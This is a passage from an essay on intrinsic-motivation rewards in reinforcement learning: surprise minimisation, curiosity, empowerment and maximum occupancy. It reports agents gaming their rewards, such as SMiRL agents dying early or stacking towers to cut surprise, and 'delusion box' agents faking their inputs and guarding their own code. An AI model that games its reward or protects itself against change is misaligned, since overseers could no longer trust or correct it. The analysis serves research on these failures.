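The reward is therefore minus the surprise of the new state. In the Tetris experiment, the board is 4 cells wide and 10 high, and each cell's probability of being full under p is the fraction of past frames in which it was full. If a cell has been full in nine frames out of ten, it lowers the reward by 0.152 bits when it is full again and by 3.322 bits when it is empty, the same figures as for the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If it had been full in only one frame out of ten, a full cell would lower the reward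 by 3.322 bits.

The agent can thus receive very different rewards for two identical boards, which is why the policy needs the parameters of p as well as the board. The parameters also allow the policy to learn how present actions change later rewards. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot standing outdoors in changeable weather. When the robot first builds a shelter, the inside is unfamiliar and so very surprising, but the robot's record soon fills with the same calm interior and the surprise falls.

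The agent's average loss is the cross-entropy between the states it visits and the fitted distribution. In SMiRL, a fixed statistical procedure improves the forecast, while the reward trains the policy to lower the loss the other way, by making the world more regular. The formula therefore fits the stated purpose well.

However, it doesn't specify which regular state to aim for. The record starts over in every episode, and p comes to assign higher probability to whatever has happened most often, much as the visitor to the Italian village came to favour spaghetti.

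### Tetris, fireballs and a cliff

Berseth and colleagues mostly chose worlds that become disorderly if the agent does nothing useful. In Tetris, falling pieces fill the board. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the player. A simulated two-legged robot slides towards a cliff, stands on a platform that moves backwards at one metre per second, or balances on a pedestal while objects hit it.

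For comparison, Berseth and colleagues trained "oracle" agents on the real objective of each task, and other agents with ICM and RND, two existing methods that reward novelty. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played Tetris almost perfectly. It stopped losing games and matched an oracle trained only with a penalty of 1 for each loss. Berseth and colleagues suggest that SMiRL may give the more useful signal because it scores every frame, while the oracle gets feedback only when it loses. The ICM and RND agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse as training went on.

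In Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. On the cliff, the robot learned to brace itself against the ground, and on the moving platform it learned to jump forward. Agents that sought novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, which produced a greater variety of falls.

Nothing in the reward refers to points, injuries or falling. If each cell of the Tetris board were full half the time, independently of the others, the average loss would be 40 bits per frame. If each were full 5% of the time, it would be 11.5 bits. Clearing rows keeps the board nearly empty, which makes each cell easy to predict. A board that stayed completely full would reduce the loss to 0 bits, but the rules of Tetris don't allow it. The agent plays well because, under those rules, good play produces the most regular sequence of boards it can keep up.

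### Standing still and dying early

The same reward favours doing nothing in a world that changes only when the agent acts. A robot alone in a quiet room sees the same state at every step if it stays still, and soon incurs almost no loss. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in such static worlds SMiRL "may trivially find low entropy policies".

One experiment measured how disorderly different game worlds are by default. It compared the entropy of the states visited by an agent trained by RND to seek novelty, an agent acting at random, and an agent trained by SMiRL. Four of the games were from Atari.

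| Game | Novelty seeker | Random player | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the Line (Doom) | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Assault | 193.1 | 181.8 | 124.9 |
| Gravitar | 198.6 | 167.8 | 141.3 |
| Berzerk | 197.2 | 180.0 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 264.4 | 269.1 | 274.9 |

Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, so only the differences within a row matter. In Defend the Line, random play produces as much variety as seeking novelty, and an agent has to learn something to reduce it. In Berzerk, random play is already about as orderly as SMiRL's, and only the novelty seeker behaves differently. Most of the Atari games that Berseth and colleagues report resemble Berzerk more than Tetris in this respect, or fall somewhere between. In River Raid, SMiRL failed even by its own measure, since its states were more varied than the random player's.

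A designer could use such a comparison to decide whether an agent should seek or avoid surprise in a given world. The two drives can also work together. ICM and RND measure novelty against everything the agent has experienced, while SMiRL measures surprise within a single episode. An agent can therefore try new things across episodes to find ways of making each episode more predictable.

SMiRL sometimes needed a bonus for visiting new places. In the HauntedHouse maze, enemies pursue the agent, and a safe room lies beyond doors that move between episodes. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the safe room. With the bonus, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. The bonus also improved the robot's gait on the moving platform.

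An agent can also reduce its surprise by dying. In early versions of the Doom experiment, the SMiRL agents ended each episode as soon as they could, because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting state. In Tetris, they lost quickly by stacking the pieces in a single tower, which kept the entropy low. A shorter game also accumulates less negative reward, because the reward for each frame is a sum of log probabilities and so is never above zero.

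Berseth and colleagues kept agents from ending an episode by losing in either game. They made the Doom player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they emptied the board after a loss but continued the episode and kept the record of past states, so losing no longer ended the penalties for surprise and added a large change to the record. The survival behaviour in these games therefore depends partly on this design choice. The robot experiments are better evidence that minimising surprise alone can produce such behaviour. Trained in episodes of fixed length, the robots still learned to avoid falling from the cliff and the pedestal, though the moving platform proved difficult.

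Like the Doom player, Klein's hungry man in the dark room can end his prediction errors by dying. The changes to the games stopped SMiRL from doing this, and natural selection might do the same for animals by removing creatures that behave this way.

### Different records, different goals

Berseth and colleagues also chose what the agent would build in Tetris by filling its record at the start of an episode with pictures of a board they wanted, such as a solid box or a checkerboard, rather than leaving the record empty. The agent then placed its pieces to produce something similar. In another experiment, they gave a robot learning to walk a record of eight earlier walks, which reduced its falls and sped up its learning.

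In these cases, p works as a preference distribution. The reward is still log p(s), but the designer's examples determine which states earn a high reward, at least until the agent's own experience outweighs them. The state representation has a similar effect, because an agent can be surprised only by what its state includes. A robot whose state left out the weather would have no reason to build a shelter. Berseth and colleagues suggest that designers could set tasks by choosing what the state includes, without writing a reward function.

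These experiments complicate the description of SMiRL's reward as intrinsic. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) call a reward intrinsic if it comes from comparing pieces of information, regardless of their meaning, and extrinsic if it does not depend on the agent's previous experience. The ordinary SMiRL reward is intrinsic by this test, because the same calculation applies to blocks, fireballs and joint angles and depends on what the agent has seen. When a designer fills the record with checkerboards, the calculation stays the same but uses content the designer supplied.

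*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies SMiRL to an agent that tries to influence how people use energy. The agent's total reward is the usual reward for managing energy plus the SMiRL reward multiplied by a weight α. Changes in people's energy use from one day to the next count as surprising, so minimising surprise means keeping their habits steady. The stated aims are to spare people an unstable system and perhaps to make the agent's learning easier. Only the second aim concerns the agent's predictions, and neither requires the agent to want predictability for its own sake.

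A trained SMiRL agent has more of what a motive requires than the program that stored a single probability of heads. Its policy takes the parameters of the agent's own expectations as input. In Tetris and Doom, the agent also uses a network that estimates the total reward to follow from each action, so it has an internal representation of future surprise that guides its choices. In HauntedHouse, it finds the doors even when they have moved, and such flexible pursuit suggests a goal.

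But training had covered doors in many positions, so a policy that had only learned to look for doors would do the same. A more informative test would give the trained agent a new way to make its input predictable, such as a switch that blanks the screen, and some evidence of what the switch does, but no further training. An agent that wanted low surprise should then use the switch, while one that had only learned habits for dodging fireballs would keep dodging. The experiments did not include such a test.

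On Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to reward-based learning, a SMiRL agent might count as having desires sooner, because it learns from a number that represents how familiar its own state is. It would desire familiar states while learning, provided that the part of the program that calculates the reward belongs to the agent. Aubret and colleagues describe a widely used model of reinforcement learning that places this calculation inside the agent, but as a way of organising the mathematics, which leaves open the philosophical question of whether the calculation belongs to the agent.

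### Looking before controlling

SMiRL assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of the world. Most agents see only part of it, and an agent that looks away from a moving object makes its observations more predictable without changing the object. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for agents with a limited view. The agent learns a model of the world that produces a belief about hidden states, including things out of sight, and it tries to minimise the entropy of these inferred states over an episode.

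Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate the aim with a goat. An agent that only wanted predictable images would avoid the goat. One that wanted to be certain of the goat's position would keep watching it. One that wanted the goat's inferred position to stay the same would have to find the goat and then stop it moving, for example by building a fence.

A calculation also shows the difference. Suppose a box jumps at random between eight places, and three agents have each settled into a routine. The table gives the average uncertainty of the agent's belief at any moment, the KL divergence of that belief from the average of all its beliefs in the episode, and the sum of the two. The sum is the entropy of the inferred positions over the whole episode, which Rhinehart and colleagues set out to minimise.

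| Agent | Uncertainty at each moment | KL from its average belief | Entropy over the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| never looks at the box | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| follows the box everywhere | 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| finds the box and freezes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent must both look and control to bring the total down. Rhinehart and colleagues argue that an earlier argument for minimising sensory surprise, made by Friston and others, goes wrong on this point. It claimed that the entropy of the senses puts a limit on the entropy of the hidden world. The proof assumes a smooth one-to-one correspondence between the world's states and the agent's observations, which fails when something can be out of sight.

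Rhinehart and colleagues' main reward, IC2, penalises only the KL divergence, so in the example it gives the agent that never looks the same score as the one that freezes the box. They leave out the uncertainty on purpose, so that the agent will explore and perhaps find a broader range of states it can keep stable. A second reward, niche creation, uses the whole sum and is closer to the stated aim. It amounts to SMiRL applied to inferred states.

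They tested these rewards in three simulated worlds. The first has an empty room and a busy room where particles move until the agent "tags" them. In the second, the agent stands in the middle of an arena and can shoot approaching monsters. In the third, a box bounces around a large room. A SMiRL agent that treated its current image as the state often hid in the empty room, as the dark room objection predicts. Agents rewarded for information gain found the moving objects and watched them but did not stop them, because a stopped object provides no new information.

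The IC2 agents found the particles and the box and stopped them, and they shot the monsters. An agent rewarded for both niche creation and information did about as well overall. The IC2 agents didn't look away, even though IC2 doesn't penalise constant ignorance, possibly because they could hardly avoid an occasional glimpse of a moving object, and each glimpse pulled their beliefs away from the average.

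Small differences in the formula visibly changed the agents' behavior. The agent with niche creation alone shot the monsters nearest to it, then turned left and right in front of the area it had cleared, which kept the others out of view. In the room with the box, the agent with the extra reward for information tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues think the agent did this because the remaining movement provided some information.

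Predictability was not quite the only drive in this system either, because curiosity helped to determine what the agent knew about. An agent has no reason to control objects that its model does not represent, so Rhinehart and colleagues trained a second policy to visit places where the model was still poor. The data from this second policy improved the model but did not directly train the controlling policy, which was rewarded for stable beliefs.

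They also warn about using such agents near living things. Several robots with this kind of reward might learn to disable one another, and a robot among animals might trap or destroy them, because a captured animal is easier to predict. The danger exists whether the agent has a motive for predictability or only a policy shaped by it. Having the motive would affect how far the behaviour spread, since the agent might then immobilise animals in ways its training had never covered.

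### Neurons and Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, including Friston, grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Based on the free energy principle, they hypothesized that the cultures would change their activity to avoid unpredictable stimulation.

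Eight electrodes stimulated the culture to signal where the ball was. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. The chip had two kinds of "motor" region, and the paddle moved up or down according to which was more active. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. When it missed, they delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds, followed by a pause, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

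The main experiment covered 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of each with the remaining fifteen. Nine mouse cultures accounted for 101 sessions and eleven human cultures for 138. As controls, Kagan and colleagues used chips that contained only nutrient fluid, cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and a simulated paddle controlled by random noise.

Only the mouse and human cultures improved. Their average rallies grew longer (t = 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells) and by the later period exceeded those of every control group. If each test paired the two periods of every session, the average improvements were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations of the change between periods. The cultures also missed fewer serves. The noise-driven paddle moved more than any other but performed no better than the other controls, so extra movement cannot explain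 the result.

Two details make the effect look somewhat weaker. The human cultures began below most of the control groups, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a poor start. Each culture also played many sessions, so the result comes from far fewer independent cultures than sessions.

A second experiment of 486 sessions compared three kinds of feedback. Some cultures received the usual bursts and random pulses. Others received silence after a miss and no burst after a hit. In the third condition, the ball bounced off the back wall after a miss and play continued, so hits and misses made no difference to the stimulation. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over time. In the later period, the silent condition did better than the condition without feedback but worse than the usual one.

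Kagan and colleagues suggest that the silent condition was still somewhat unpredictable, because the ball restarted in a random direction after each miss. On their interpretation, the more unpredictable the consequence of missing, the more the cultures learned. But the random pulses also had twice the voltage of the regular burst, enough in theory to force a cell to fire whatever state it was in, and lasted forty times as long. A culture that learned to avoid strong, disruptive stimulation would behave in the same way. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by delivering the pulses after a miss in a fixed pattern, while keeping their voltage, duration and number the same.

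Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the cells' activity as a stand-in for average surprise. As they had predicted, this entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. However, when they adjusted for the amount of activity, entropy was higher after silence than after the pulses, even though the cultures learned less from silence. They accept that the entropy inside a culture need not match that of its input, that minimising entropy may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour, and that their results are supportive but "not conclusive".

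### The word "sentience"

Most of the public dispute concerned the paper's claim that the cultures were sentient. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. By that definition, the SMiRL agents would presumably be sentient too. Thirty neuroscientists and other researchers questioned the central claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior" in a letter to the journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023).

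Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used "sentience" in a deflationary, technical sense, much as "surprise" and "belief" are used in the free energy literature. They also proposed that papers in the field include glossaries. Their definition answers the charge that the term was undefined, but it also means that the experiment provides no evidence that the cultures felt anything.

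People do not always keep to a paper's definition of a word in its title. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids "sentience" because some writers use it for responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. The subtitle of the ethics paper *Playing Brains* refers to the challenges of "silicon sentience". When the results came out, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that they were "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

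The word "motivation" needs the same care, because the experiment could have compelled the neurons to change their activity without giving them a motive to do so. In discussing why stimulation alone did not produce learning, Kagan and colleagues write that "there must be a motivation" for behaviour that influences the stimulus. In a press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, Kagan says that the team's interaction with the neurons "compels them to modify their activity".

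Kagan and colleagues describe a possible mechanism. Bursts of rapid, regular stimulation can strengthen the connections between neurons, while random pulses can disrupt them. If a pattern of activity happens to move the paddle to the ball, the burst after the hit makes that pattern more stable. The random pulses after a miss disturb the pattern, and a different one may replace it. Over several minutes, patterns that lead to hits would tend to last longer. The blog The NESS (2022) gives a similar explanation, that predictable stimulation reinforced random firings that happened to go in the right direction. It adds that Pong was a metaphor, because the same signals could be displayed in hundreds of other ways.

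On this explanation, the stimulation selects among patterns of activity, and the culture doesn't need to represent the ball, the paddle or the predictability of its input. Swapping the two motor regions would not show whether it does, because the same process would find a new pattern that worked. A better test would first let the culture learn how its firing moves the paddle, with no consequences for hitting or missing. Misses would then start to bring random pulses. If the culture began to hit the ball immediately, before the pulses had time to reshape its connections, it would be using what it had learned to avoid them. The cultures that Kagan and colleagues observed over several days showed little sign of this ability, since they seemed to learn the game again in every session.

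## Rewards for information, control and variety

SMiRL's reward was log p(s), so its agent received less reward for entering unfamiliar states. Reversing the sign rewards surprise. Engineers had used such rewards for years before SMiRL, usually to help an agent find a rare outside reward such as the exit of a maze. Other researchers reward an agent for learning, for having influence over what it will observe, or for behaving in varied ways.

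### Curiosity and the noisy television

The simplest curious agent has a model q that predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. Its reward is the model's surprise:

r = −log q(s′ | s, a)

Prediction errors are large in the parts of the world that the model has not learned. The agent is rewarded for going there, and as the model improves, the reward fades and the agent moves on. This works only if errors shrink with practice. Random static on a television screen never becomes predictable, and neither does a fair coin. An agent that knows the coin is fair still gets 1 bit of surprise from every toss, so it can collect 1 bit of reward per toss forever without learning anything.

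Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error learned to reach the goal much more slowly when the television was there.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. On his view, which Aubret and colleagues adopt as a starting point, organisms want to compress the information they receive. Let h be everything the agent has observed so far, and let ℓ(h) be the number of bits its model needs to encode h. When the model changes, the agent's reward is its compression progress:

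r = ℓ_old(h) − ℓ_new(h)

Suppose the agent has seen 100 tosses, 90 of them heads. A model that gives heads 50% needs 100 bits to encode them, and one that gives heads 90% needs 46.9, so the agent gets a one-time reward of 53.1 bits for discovering the better model. A fair coin gives almost no reward. If it lands heads 55 times in 100, a model that gives heads 55% saves 0.7 bits, which is less than it takes to write down the new probability. A dark room also gives no reward once the agent has compressed it. The agent therefore gets the most reward where there is a pattern it has not yet found but is able to find. The digits of π follow a short rule, but an agent that cannot discover the rule gets no more reward from them than from static.

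Information gain puts a number on what the agent can expect to learn before it looks. Let θ be the unknown facts about how the world works, such as the coin's bias, and let D be the data so far. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use the identity

I(θ; S′ | D) = H(S′ | D) − average over θ of H(S′ | θ)

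The right-hand side is the expected surprise of the next state, minus the surprise that would remain if the agent knew θ. If the agent initially knows nothing about a coin and uses the same (n + 1)/(t + 2) rule as before, the two rewards change as follows.

| Tosses seen, half of them heads | Expected prediction-error reward for the next toss | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.279 bits |
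| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 10,000 | 1 bit | 0.00007 bits |

Over the first 10,000 tosses, the prediction-error agent collects about 10,000 bits and the information-gain agent about 6.

However, the coin becomes boring only if the agent is rewarded for information about the coin's bias. Before each look, the agent also doesn't know which side of the coin has landed up, and looking removes that one bit of uncertainty. An agent rewarded for information about the present state of the world would therefore watch the coin forever, as Rhinehart and colleagues' information-seeking agents followed moving objects without stopping them. Expected free energy usually includes this kind of information, but Furutanpey and Dustdar deliberately leave it out of their reward.

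Engineers have tried other remedies. One is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. Models that learn from the same noise settle on the same average, so their disagreement fades even though each one's errors stay large. Another is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and subtract it. Furutanpey and Dustdar go further and charge the agent for irreducible noise:

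U = information gain − λ × (average over θ of H(S′ | θ))

If λ is 0.1, the first look at the unknown coin is worth 0.207 bits, but after ten tosses another look is worth −0.037 bits, so the agent investigates the coin and then avoids it. Furutanpey and Dustdar present this as surprise minimisation emerging from information seeking, but they acknowledge that they added the penalty themselves. Without it (λ = 0), an agent that had learned all about the coin would have no reason to prefer a quiet room to watching it.

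Their working program doesn't compute the information gain either. They tried to estimate it from the disagreement between several networks, but the networks became so alike that the disagreement was only about 0.0000001. The program instead uses a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action in a given situation. For the coin, this bonus falls at about the same rate as the information gain. But in general, it would also fall for an action the agent had tried many times and still didn't understand.

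### Control without using it

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a reward for influence, called empowerment, in 2005. Information theorists call the most information that a channel can carry its capacity. Empowerment treats the agent's next few actions A as the input to a channel and a later observation O as the output. As Kiefer sets it out, it is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max over P(A) of I(A; O)

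where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A). The first entropy measures how varied the observations can be, and the second how uncertain they remain once the actions are known. Someone whose remote control reliably selects any of eight television channels has 3 bits of empowerment over the screen. If the remote ignores the buttons and picks a channel at random, the screen is just as varied but the empowerment is zero. A remote with two buttons that each work 90% of the time, and otherwise select the other channel, gives 0.531 bits.

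The formula takes the maximum over all the ways the agent might act, so it measures what the agent *could* do. A driver with a full tank has the same empowerment whether or not she ever leaves the driveway. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects behaviour in a simulated building with four rooms and a food source in each. The empowerment agent stood in the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places within five steps. It went to the food whenever its energy ran low, then returned to the middle.

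### Variety for its own sake

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for actually doing varied things. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, the reward at each step is

r = −α log π(a | s) − β log p(s′ | s, a)

On average, the reward is α times the entropy of the agent's actions plus β times the entropy of their consequences. The weights α and β therefore determine how much varied actions and varied consequences count. Later rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step.

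Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue for the logarithm much as Ortega and Braun do. They require the gain from taking a path to change smoothly with the path's probability, and the expected gains to add up over the steps. But they require less probable paths to bring a larger gain, whereas Ortega and Braun require more probable events to have a higher reward. Additivity produces the logarithm in both proofs, and the assumption about probability fixes its sign. Neither proof shows why an agent should prefer one sign to the other.

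An agent that values variety may walk straight to food rather than move at random and starve, because staying alive lets it vary its actions later. Suppose it always has four actions while alive, γ is 0.9, only action entropy counts, and it has three steps of energy left. Food that would keep it alive forever is three steps away. Wandering at random earns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 bits before the agent dies. Walking straight to the food earns nothing for three steps, but the agent can then vary its actions forever, which is worth 14.58 bits after discounting.

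Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain goals in general this way. In their account, animals eat in order to keep moving, rather than the reverse. In their simulated four-room building, the occupancy agent visited every room, while an agent rewarded for food stayed mostly near one source. In another simulation, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach food. The occupancy mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of cases. The researchers gave the reward-driven agents enough random moves to match the occupancy agents' lifespans, so differences in lifespan do not explain the difference in behavior.

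The simulations show that a reward for variety can produce food-seeking, but not that animals eat for this reason, since a reward for food produces food-seeking too. The reason a motive evolved also need not be part of what the animal wants. Aubret and colleagues cite the view that curiosity survived because it led to useful skills, but even if that is right, a curious animal might value exploration for its own sake.

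The noisy-television problem can return, depending on the weights. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms unpredictable, so that any action an agent took there moved it to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that room, while those that gave more weight to the future spent less because they could not count on reaching food from there.

In a further simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined its pet, which moved at random. When the agent was rewarded only for the entropy of its own actions, the fence was open about half the time. When the entropy of their consequences was rewarded equally, the agent almost always left the fence open. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent gains only because the pet's position is part of the agent's state and a roaming pet is harder to predict, so it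 would do the same for a rolling ball. Rhinehart and colleagues warned that robots rewarded for predictability might trap animals. Neither that reward nor the occupancy agent's includes the animal's welfare.

Action entropy also depends on how the designer lists the actions. In a room with sixteen buttons that do nothing, pressing them at random earns 4 bits per step if only actions count, so the occupancy agent has a reason to go there. The room adds no empowerment because the buttons don't affect what the agent observes. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discuss a related choice, in which the reward measures how far the agent's policy departs from a default instead of measuring the policy's entropy. This removes the agent's preference for places with many actions, but they reject it because it conflicts with their aim of occupying as much space as possible.

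### Three agents and two hidden meals

Kiefer objected that the early experiments let every agent see the whole state of the world, so active inference's ambiguity term had no effect. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) address this objection in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* with a five-by-five grid that has food sources in two opposite corners. Each source fills and empties at random, and an agent can tell whether a source holds food only by standing on it. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and the agent can store at most 30.

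The occupancy agent counted only action entropy. The active inference agent had no preference among positions or energy levels, except that it assigned a low probability to having no energy. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead. The corners are eight steps apart, so from the nearer source it could not take the distant one into account.

The occupancy agent travelled between the two sources. It explored when it had more than 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. The active inference agent settled beside one source and survived for a long time. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source.

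The active inference agent's behaviour depended on a setting d, which controls how strictly it follows its scores. Raising d from 0.5 to 10 lengthened its life but reduced the entropy of the squares it visited from 2.7 to 0.7 nats (visiting all 25 squares equally would give 3.2). At d = 0.8, its lifespan and the randomness of its actions were both close to the occupancy agent's, but it crossed between the sources only 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. Agents whose actions are about equally random can therefore explore very different amounts. The occupancy agent plans ahead to reach places where it can vary its actions, whereas the active inference agent only adds randomness at the moment it chooses an action.

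The way the grid represents seeing nothing may exaggerate the contrast. When the agent is away from a food source, its signal about that source is a fair coin toss. Ambiguity is therefore 2 bits when the agent is away from both sources and 1 bit when it stands on one, so standing on a source improves its score even when it needs neither food nor information. If the signal for seeing nothing were a constant blank, the agent would know just as much, but the ambiguity would be zero everywhere. The active inference agent might then spend less time in its corner. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect it to explore more in a world with many hidden variables to learn about.

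### The delusion box

All of these agents face a different problem if they can tamper with their own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) model their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that considers every computable world its observations might come from. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can still reason about what it would choose. Ring and Orseau add a "delusion box", which lets the agent choose its own inputs.

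A delusion box lets an agent change its own input. A reinforcement learner wants high rewards, which arrive as part of its input. LessWrong's *delusion box* explains that it would therefore replace the input with whatever signals the highest reward, regardless of the effect on the world. A goal-seeking agent has the same incentive if its goal is to *observe* something, since the box can display it. A prediction-seeking agent can set the box to show the same thing forever and never make another error, which gives it the predictability of a dark room wherever it goes.

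The knowledge-seeking agent is different because the box shows it only what the agent itself has put there. It might study how the box works, but afterwards the box hides the rest of the world, where the agent could still learn something. In a second stage, Ring and Orseau also let the world read and rewrite the agent's program. They conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent, of the four, "behaves completely as expected". The reinforcement learner acts, under reasonable conditions, exactly like an agent whose only task is to protect its own code. This makes sense because once the box supplies the highest reward, damage to the agent is the main thing that could end that reward.

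*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that needs no teacher and aims to explore its world completely. Two years later, Orseau and two colleagues published a version for worlds that contain chance. This agent's reward is information gain, so it does not treat noise as information, whereas a box set to show static would be ideal for an agent rewarded for prediction error. Empowerment has a different weakness. If an agent can choose any of 1,024 pictures for the box to display, it has 10 bits of control over its next observation, possibly more than it has anywhere else, so it would want to keep the box and the ability to reset it.

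An agent can also avoid the box without seeking knowledge. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of over its inputs. Similarly, a person who cares about her health would refuse a machine that only showed her good test results. The approach requires an accurate model, but the paper points out that an agent without one has more immediate problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

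By definition, these agents choose whatever scores highest, so they have the motives their formulas describe. But a trained agent might ignore the box for the same reason that a SMiRL agent might ignore a switch that blanks the screen.

### Is it all constrained entropy maximisation?

Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy are versions of one principle, entropy maximisation under constraints. The idea comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who recommended the most uncertain distribution that is consistent with what one knows. Empowerment maximises the entropy of observations while keeping them controllable. The expected free energy of a plan can be written as

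G = average of −log P(s, o) − H(S)

In physics, the first term would be an energy and the second an entropy. The agent keeps its future states varied while avoiding those that are improbable under its model. Kiefer thinks maximum occupancy has a hidden constraint, the division of the world into the agent's actions and everything else.

He supports this with an argument about death. The simulations treat death as a state where nothing varies, but a real body decays, which increases entropy. Suppose a living agent chooses among four actions with predictable results, and a dead one drifts at random among sixteen arrangements of its parts. If actions and consequences count equally, living yields 2 bits per step and death yields 4, so the agent should prefer to die. If only actions count, living yields 2 bits and death yields none. Kiefer is therefore right that entropy alone does not produce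 a will to live, and that the agent survives because the formula treats its own actions as special. A defender of maximum occupancy could reasonably reply that death does end one's actions and that the theory's whole point is to value one's own varied activity, but this means the agent values something more specific than entropy.

We can infer little about what an agent wants from the shared form, because it allows such different constraints. An agent that sees the state directly and minimises G becomes the matching agent described earlier. One such agent might spend 99% of its time in a dark room and another only half, depending on their preference distributions, but both maximise entropy under a constraint. So does Ortega and Braun's decision-maker, whatever its utilities are.

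Kiefer grants that constraints can change behaviour a great deal, and notes that an agent which commits to one goal no longer keeps its options open. He argues that active inference, properly formulated, should maximise the entropy of plans as well. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not test that version, which in their grid would presumably have behaved more like the occupancy agent. That result would support Kiefer's view that the formulas are closely related, but it would not show that animals follow any of them.

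### Does the hardware have to follow the objective?

In a later paper, *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) makes the stronger claim that an agent is really governed by such an objective if and only if its thermodynamics directly carries out its thinking. Uncertainty in the agent's beliefs would then be actual variability in its physical parts. He thinks this is true of brains but not of conventional digital computers.

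His reason is that a digital computer works by suppressing physical fluctuations. Its circuits turn varying voltages into exact ones and zeros, and if too much of the variation got through, the program would crash. An agent simulated on a computer may calculate an entropy, but the entropy of the hardware doesn't move it to act. Kiefer compares the simulation to a sign with letters made of fire. The message depends on the shape someone gave the flames, and any other light source would do. In an organism, he argues, small fluctuations combine to produce the behaviour of the whole, so its actions originate within it. He regards desires as states that help generate action from within, and concludes that simulated agents do not have them.

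Kiefer is right to distinguish calculating a quantity from being physically driven by it. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator does add, and his argument works only if desire is more like wetness than like addition. Suppose two robots have the same beliefs and would act the same way in every situation, but one gets its randomness from heat and the other from a program. The theory that desires are dispositions to act on one's beliefs implies that the robots have the same desires. Kiefer needs a reason to reject that theory, and the claim that only the first robot's actions come "from within" assumes much of what he wants to show.

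The sufficiency claim has to rely on the word "thinking", because a marble settling in a bowl follows its physical objective as closely as anything could, yet has no beliefs about the bowl. Kiefer does include some surprising cases. He treats fire as a minimal form of life, and says that on his account even plankton share the basic kind of motivation that humans have.

Kiefer also predicts that simulated agents will tend to cheat their own reward systems because they lack real motivation. The delusion box counts against this explanation. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker and reinforcement learner are both abstract programs with no physical dynamics, but only the reinforcement learner has a reason to feed itself false inputs, because the two have different objectives. Kiefer also acknowledges that people, whose brains do meet his condition for real motivation on his account, sometimes take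 drugs to stimulate their own reward systems.

Kiefer adds that living things can change their own goals, whereas a simulated agent would use its current reward function to decide whether to change it. He admits that someone who takes up meditation to become calmer is also acting on her current goals, but answers that the practice may change her in ways she neither foresaw nor intended. But unforeseen changes can happen to a digital learner too, and they don't show that its original goals were unreal.

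### One name for opposite rewards

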